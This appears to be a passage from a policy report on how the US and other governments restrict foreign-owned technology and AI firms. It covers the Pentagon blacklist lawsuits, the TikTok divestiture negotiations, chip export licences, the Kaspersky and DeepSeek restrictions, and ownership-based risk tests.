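On appeal, Hesai won on procedure. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the Pentagon should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before deciding. Officials objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to the Chinese state. Judge Garcia found this unconvincing because Hesai was already on the list and knew that the Pentagon was interested in it. But he left the listing in place while officials redo the process.

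DJI made the same complaint about notice as Hesai but lost, in an opinion by the same judge four days earlier. Hesai pointed out that a listing automatically excludes a company from some government contracts. DJI instead argued that the stigma of being listed had largely shut it out of its business, which is hard to believe of a company with about 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market. The court held that DJI had forfeited the argument that worked for Hesai (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*).

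DJI won on one point. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons instead, which judges may not do. The lower court can now read the unredacted explanation, so DJI could still lose.

WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, won the clearest recent victory in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Pentagon said that a fund run by a state-owned aviation company owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi, but that figure was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi. WuXi calculated that a 5.32 per cent stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It estimated that the fund's actual holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 per cent of the company.

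The Pentagon had also treated WuXi as a partner of Chinese universities with defence links because paperwork for drug trials at the universities' hospitals named WuXi's laboratories. The University of Michigan had a more prominent role in the same paperwork, and the judge remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make that university a Chinese military company too.

| Company | Result in court | What it gained |
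|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Judge blocked the listing, March 2021 | Removal from the list two months later |
| Hesai | Lost in 2025, won on procedure in August 2026 | A chance to answer the evidence; still listed |
| DJI | Lost in 2025, partly won in August 2026 | Another hearing on one point; still listed |
| WuXi AppTec | Judge blocked the listing, August 2026 | Relief until the case ends |

Xiaomi and WuXi did best because they could show that officials had handled the evidence badly. DJI mostly disputed the inferences officials drew from the evidence. A Chinese planning agency had recognised the company as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. The Pentagon inferred from a news article that DJI was receiving these benefits, and the court found the inference reasonable. Judges defer heavily to officials on national security, but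 they won't excuse a plain misreading or supply an explanation that officials failed to give.

That is worrying for AI developers because many receive some kind of state support. TikTok lost partly because Congress named it in the law. An agency has to show that a company fits the definition Congress wrote, which gives the company a finding to challenge in court, but TikTok had no such finding to challenge.

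### Has an AI developer sued?

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in California on 23 June 2026, two weeks after the department listed it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, the Pentagon had cited affiliations with China's industry ministry and, indirectly, its regulator of state-owned assets. Alibaba denies any military ties.

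Alibaba's most urgent problem was a rule about lobbyists. The Pentagon may not hire a contractor whose lobbyists also represent a company on its blacklist. Fortune (2026) reported that lobbyists had to choose between Chinese clients and American defence contractors, and dropped the Chinese clients. In July the judge, Eumi Lee, suspended the rule for Alibaba while she considered the matter. The Pentagon had agreed to the pause, so it was less of a victory than it appeared.

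On 26 October the judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction against the rule. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, reported that Alibaba had fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the listing and can now keep lobbyists who also work for defence contractors. So far Alibaba has regained a way to argue against its designation, but it has not weakened the designation and is still on the list.

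A case that CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, brought in August may also matter to Alibaba. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), expects the case to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough to justify a listing. The Pentagon alleges those ties in Alibaba's case.

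Zhipu would find it harder to win in court because it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is part of the export controls that Congress has exempted from the Administrative Procedure Act. Xiaomi and WuXi won under that act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by officials. Zhipu objected publicly to its listing but is not known to have sued.

Even an American developer can struggle to challenge the Pentagon in court. Anthropic sued in March 2026 after the Pentagon declared it a risk to the US supply chain in a dispute over safeguards on its AI. A California judge blocked a wider government ban on Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). Two weeks later, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the Pentagon's declaration while it reviewed the case (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for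 Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

### What ByteDance's lobbying bought

ByteDance spent about $270,000 on federal lobbying in 2019, according to its disclosure filings. Its spending rose to $2.6 million in 2020, about $5 million in both 2021 and 2022, $8.7 million in 2023 and $10.4 million in 2024. The 2024 total was only about 0.07% of TikTok's estimated US revenue. The filings exclude most advertising and public relations, so the whole campaign cost more.

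On 7 March 2024, as a House committee prepared to vote on the divestiture bill, TikTok showed many American users a full-screen message urging them to call their representative. The app used their postcode to find the number. Congressional offices received so many calls, many of them from teenagers, that some turned off their phones. The committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to none. The full House passed it six days later by a large majority.

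Some of the bill's supporters said the calls had persuaded wavering members to back it, by showing that a Chinese-owned company could mobilise millions of Americans in a few hours. That is plausible, but the claim also suits them. The 50–0 vote suggests that the bill was already in a very strong position. The campaign failed to stop it, and nobody can show how many votes the campaign changed in either direction.

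ByteDance's American shareholders may have had more influence. Susquehanna, a trading firm co-founded by the Republican donor Jeff Yass, owned about 15 per cent of the company. Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020, met Yass in early March 2024 and came out against the ban within days. Trump said they had not discussed TikTok. He had other reasons to change his mind, including his dislike of Facebook, which stood to gain from a ban, and later his own popularity on TikTok. His opposition had little effect in the House, where only 15 Republicans voted against the bill.

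The law that Biden signed on 24 April 2024 gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, up from 180 in the House's March bill. Under the shorter deadline, the ban would have started on 21 October 2024, before the election and with Biden in office. The longer one expired on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump took over. The extra 90 days probably helped TikTok more than the phone campaign did. Senators had wanted more time for a sale, and there is no public evidence that ByteDance's lobbyists won the extension.

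### TikTok on the negotiating table

When TikTok came back online in January 2025, it credited President Trump's efforts in a message to users. Its chief executive, Shou Chew, attended the inauguration the next day. Both gestures made sense because the company was relying on Trump not to enforce the law.

In March 2025 Trump suggested that he might lower tariffs on China in return for its approval of a TikTok deal. But in early April, when a deal was close, he announced large new tariffs. ByteDance's representatives then told the White House that Beijing would not approve a sale until the two governments had discussed trade, so the company could no longer settle the matter alone.

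American and Chinese negotiators agreed on the outline of a TikTok deal in Madrid that September, during wider trade talks. US officials said they had refused to trade national security for an app and had been ready to let it shut down in the United States. They presented the deal as giving Americans control of TikTok. Chinese officials described an agreement to license the algorithm, along with a consensus on reducing barriers to investment. After Trump and Xi spoke by telephone a few days later, Beijing said it hoped the United States would treat Chinese companies fairly. There has been little sign since then that Washington has done so.

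The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October. Washington halved a 20 per cent tariff imposed over fentanyl and suspended the BIS affiliates rule. Beijing paused new controls on rare-earth minerals and promised to buy American soybeans. China's commerce ministry also said it would work with the United States to resolve the TikTok issue. Neither government published terms linking these concessions to TikTok, so there is no way to tell which of them, if any, were made in exchange for a deal on the app.

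Through bargaining, ByteDance kept the app alive and retained the algorithm and much of the profit, which the lawsuits and lobbying could not achieve. But Trump's freedom to ignore the deadline gave him a great deal of influence over the terms. He said in September 2025 that the United States would receive "a tremendous fee" for arranging the deal. A company that needs a president's continued goodwill also has reason to avoid annoying him. That is partly why users were quick to suspect political motives when posts critical of Trump seemed to disappear in January 2026, although nobody has shown that he or his officials were involved.

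### Is AI access up for negotiation too?

The United States has used chips as a bargaining tool with China. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Nvidia's H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks. The government's cut of the revenue from chip sales is also hard to explain on security grounds alone.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. The Pentagon posted its new list of military companies on 13 February and withdrew it about an hour later, while Trump was planning a visit to Beijing. Diplomacy is the obvious explanation, but the Pentagon gave no reason, even when WuXi formally asked for one. The government has also extended the suspension of the affiliates rule and taken no punitive action against Chinese developers over distillation. This fits the idea that Washington is more lenient with Chinese AI companies when it wants something from Beijing.

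But the Pentagon published the list after all on 8 June. Two weeks later Beijing announced sanctions on ten American military-related companies, Tang reported, though the timing alone does not prove retaliation. In November BIS introduced the remote-access rule the same week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and added Megaspeed to the Entity List a few days later. Tightening controls so close to the meeting suggests that some officials want them whatever happens in the trade talks, rather than treating access to computing power simply as a bargaining chip.

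AI access is also harder to bargain over than TikTok was. The TikTok dispute concerned one business, and the president could spare it by declining to enforce one law. He cannot order OpenAI or Anthropic to accept Chinese customers as part of a trade deal, and when he approved sales of H200 chips, Beijing kept them out of China. Concessions on AI also tend to be temporary. The government has suspended the affiliates rule, for example, but has not withdrawn it.

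## What does the case mean for AI developers from other countries?

A French or Korean AI developer has little reason to fear a ban like TikTok's, because the 2024 divestiture law applies only to companies controlled from four countries. It has more reason to worry about US controls on chip exports. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempted American-owned companies there. Other governments have also started treating foreign AI, including American AI, much as the United States treated TikTok.

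### Which countries count as adversaries

The divestiture law borrows its four-country list from a military procurement law about magnets and tungsten in the U.S. Code (2022). Other US rules use longer lists:

| Rule | Countries besides China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Who can change the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 divestiture law | None | Congress |
| Commerce's supply-chain power | Cuba and the "Maduro Regime" of Venezuela | The commerce secretary |
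| Justice Department rule on bulk personal data | Cuba and Venezuela | The attorney general, if the State and Commerce departments agree |
| 2025 law on American investment abroad | Cuba and Venezuela under Maduro | Congress |
| Chip rules on parent companies | Other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iraq and Lebanon | BIS |

A Lebanese AI company would have the same trouble as ByteDance renting a large cluster of Nvidia chips, although the divestiture law would not affect it.

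The lists can be out of date. According to eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, the supply-chain list still named Nicolás Maduro in August 2026, seven months after American forces captured him. The commerce secretary can also add a country without warning, and the change applies to deals already under way. A developer from an unlisted country should also check its shareholders, because a 20 per cent stake held by investors based in China is enough to meet the divestiture law's test.

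### What companies from friendly countries still face

CFIUS can review a purchase of an American business by a buyer from any country. In January 2025, Joe Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. Trump approved the deal that June, after the companies gave the US government a "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. A French AI developer could face this kind of review if it tried to buy a Californian start-up, but not if it only sold to Americans.

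Selling to the US government is harder. Since April 2025 the White House has told federal agencies to favour American-made AI where the law allows. A foreign-owned company that wants classified work must also insulate its American business from its foreign parent, usually by putting US citizens in charge under an agreement with the government. BAE Systems, a British arms company, has long worked for the Pentagon this way.

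BAE's arrangement, with its vetted directors and American staff, looks a lot like Project Texas. Washington accepted the British company's arrangement but rejected ByteDance's. The difference is partly technical, since engineers in Beijing were constantly updating TikTok's algorithm, but US officials also trust the British government more than China's.

Some American limits on foreign ownership make no exception for allies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417*, on the divestiture bill, points out that the United States has restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than a century. Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy television stations.

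### Kaspersky had the same problem as TikTok

The argument against TikTok works almost unchanged against a Russian company. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the antivirus and cybersecurity software of Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow. It was the first such ban under the supply-chain power, according to International Trade Insights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gave three main reasons:

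1. Russian law requires Kaspersky to help the FSB, Russia's security service, and the company did not dispute this.
2. Antivirus software runs at the core of an operating system, so the people who control it can reach everything on the computer.
3. Moscow could use that access to install malicious code, or have Kaspersky hold back an update that would protect a chosen victim.

The department's public reasons concern what Moscow could do through Kaspersky, and they include no case of Moscow using the company against an American customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that Russian hackers used the software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor, but Kaspersky denied helping them. The department also said the quality of the software was irrelevant. A product could protect its users very well and still give Moscow a way into their computers.

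Kaspersky already processed North American users' threat data in Switzerland. It offered to change its American staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. Officials said that employees in Russia would still have access, and that the company's leaders could rewrite its internal policies at any time. They also said that none of the proposed measures would be "completely effective". Hardly any security measure meets that standard, so a company held to it can't really pass.

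The department first took up the case in August 2021 and gave Kaspersky a chance to answer its findings before the ban. Kaspersky had more of a hearing than TikTok got from Congress, but it had no option to save its business by selling it. It had to stop signing new American customers on 20 July 2024 and stop sending updates on 29 September. The ban also covered Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, because buyers might not know it was there.

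The department exempted Kaspersky's training courses and threat reports because they only provide information. The same distinction would be useful for AI. An AI agent that reads a user's files, runs commands and takes instructions from its developer's servers has much in common with antivirus software, while a downloaded model that answers questions on an offline computer has very little in common with it.

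### G42 changed sides

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got much further by changing its conduct, although its country was never on the adversary lists. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In late 2023, after American officials raised concerns about its Chinese ties, G42 said it would phase out Huawei hardware (Fortune (2023)). "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said (Fortune (2024)). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and a White House adviser praised the deal for pushing out Huawei.

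It is less clear how completely G42 broke with China. According to EnterpriseAM, it had sold all its Chinese investments by February 2024, including a $100 million stake in ByteDance. But Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that a company called Lunate had taken over G42's China fund, which still held stakes in units of ByteDance. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees Lunate as well.

Washington kept approving chip exports. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on strict security and reporting conditions. In July 2026 the government let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires both companies to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply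 again to keep their approval.

G42's executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. By then G42 had also built monitoring into its data centres to American specifications. Each concession has earned G42 another temporary permission, so the concessions have reduced its political risk without ending it.

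The Trump administration encouraged MGX, an investment firm that G42 helped found and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, to join the group buying into TikTok's American business, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025). Because the UAE is not on the divestiture law's list, MGX's 15 per cent of the TikTok joint venture does not count towards the 20 per cent limit. Nobody has shown that MGX gives Beijing any influence over TikTok, but the law's test does not take its chairman's other investments into account.

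The administration may also have had other motives for helping the Emiratis. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, and that in the July rule the administration promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee argue that the administration helped the UAE despite serious security concerns about G42. They are the president's opponents, but *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) also found it unclear what the United States got in return. G42 may be a poor model for a developer without that much money or access.

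### Licences for Singapore and Malaysia

Cutting Chinese ties does not exempt companies in Singapore and Malaysia from US licensing rules for AI chips. Suppose a Singaporean AI developer with no Chinese shareholders or customers orders 1,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Johor, and Microsoft orders the same number for the building next door. Only the Singaporean company would now need a US licence.

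The US government wants to stop chip smuggling to China, but a company that keeps perfect records of its own chips can do little about smuggling by others nearby. The Bureau of Industry and Security can extend the requirement to more countries and is taking comments on the rule until 18 January 2027.

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded by seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Experts quoted by CNA expected the rule to hurt Southeast Asia's reputation and AI plans, though it could also prompt governments to supervise chips more closely (CNA, 2026, *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*). More restrictions may follow, since American lawmakers want to add several export controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs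 put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*).

The chip rules for Southeast Asia and the UAE go beyond the reasoning that Congress applied to TikTok. The divestiture law required ByteDance to find owners outside four countries, and an Emirati investor was acceptable. The chip rules favour American companies, which makes them the more worrying precedent for developers from most of the world.

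### India's ban and the restrictions on DeepSeek

India banned TikTok before the United States tried to. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers, the government blocked 59 Chinese apps. It used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows blocking for reasons including national security and public order. TikTok then had about 200 million users in India, twice as many as in the United States. The government invited the companies to respond, then made the ban permanent in January 2021 without ever offering ByteDance the chance to sell.

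The Indian government said it banned the apps because they were sending Indians' data abroad without permission. The timing suggests that it also wanted to punish China, which a better privacy policy would not have changed. Much of TikTok's Indian audience moved to YouTube and Instagram, so foreign companies still held their data, though these companies were American.

When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, several governments restricted it within weeks. They used quite different laws:

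| Place | What the authorities did in 2025 | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | EU privacy law |
| Taiwan | Barred government agencies and critical infrastructure from using it | Public-sector information-security rules |
| Australia | Told federal agencies to remove it | The government's protective security policy |
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads for about two months | National privacy law |
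| Berlin | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | EU rules on data transfers and online platforms |
| Czech Republic | Barred public bodies from using it | A warning from the national cybersecurity agency |

The Taiwanese, Australian and Czech measures keep the product out of government, and DeepSeek can do little to reverse them. The company has more influence over the outcome of privacy cases. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores in late April.

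Italy had already treated an American company similarly. Its privacy regulator stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, and the service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. DeepSeek instead told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In early 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers.

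### American AI has the same trouble abroad

China has restricted foreign internet companies for much longer than the United States has. It blocked Facebook in 2009. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. ChatGPT and Claude are unavailable in China partly because of these controls and partly because their developers refuse to sell there. American companies that want AI features in their Chinese products tend to use local models. Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for iPhones, and Tesla chose Doubao and DeepSeek for its cars.

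American cloud companies already work in China under an arrangement like the one TikTok ended up with in the United States. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's Azure service there under licence, because China does not let a foreign company run a public cloud by itself. Microsoft supplies the technology, and 21Vianet operates the data centres and deals with the customers.

European governments worry about American law much as Washington worries about Chinese law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened, and TikTok has given foreign governments almost the same assurance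 about China.

The American and Chinese legal systems differ a great deal in practice. Microsoft publicly fought an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland up to the Supreme Court, and it is very hard to imagine ByteDance doing the same in Beijing. But the case ended when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the question in the government's favour, and independent courts can enforce such a law even if Europeans dislike it.

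Europeans also fear losing access to American technology. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court. A similar order from Washington could do more damage than spying to a European company that has built its products on an American AI model.

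France has responded with its own ownership test. A cloud provider can earn the country's security certificate for sensitive services only if no single non-European shareholder owns more than 24 per cent of it and non-European shareholders together own no more than 39 per cent. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and is a subsidiary of the French company Thales, earned the certificate in December 2025. France, China and the United States have all accepted foreign technology on the condition that a local company operates it.

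### Is it fair to judge a company by its owner?

The argument for judging companies by ownership is that what governments fear most is a secret order from Beijing or Moscow, which they cannot detect until a company obeys it, and perhaps not even then. They can see who owns a company and where it is headquartered, which helps show who could give such an order. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company that is being sued must step aside, even if nobody has proved bias.

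A judge can sell the shares, however, while Kaspersky could not stop being Russian without becoming a different company. If nothing a company does can clear it, it has little reason to spend money on safeguards. TikTok spent heavily on Project Texas and Kaspersky moved data processing to Switzerland, yet both lost. South Korea got DeepSeek to change its behaviour within weeks because the regulator named a fault the company could fix.

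Ownership is also a fairly crude measure of risk. The US government was right to consider ByteDance's engineers in Beijing and not just its mostly non-Chinese shareholders, but it scrutinized MGX less closely. A test based only on share ownership will miss some risks and punish some harmless companies. It also gives companies an incentive to change their shareholdings instead of their access to data.

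The evidence that such tests provoke retaliation is mixed. China was blocking American platforms years before TikTok became an issue in Washington, and India acted over its own border dispute with China. China's decision in May 2023 to bar operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American company, looks more like retaliation. It came seven months after the first broad American chip controls, and Beijing cited security risks without publishing details. Imitation may be a bigger danger for American developers than retaliation, since their own government has shown other countries how to exclude a foreign company without proving wrongdoing.

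Ownership is best treated as a reason to examine a company more closely. It justifies a ban only where the product needs constant, deep access that outsiders can't check. Kaspersky's antivirus software fits that description, and so would an AI agent run from a hostile country with control of a power company's computers. The case for a ban is much weaker for a model that the customer can run and test without its developer. It is weaker still for the Singaporean company waiting for its 1,000 chips, because the company could let American inspectors count them.
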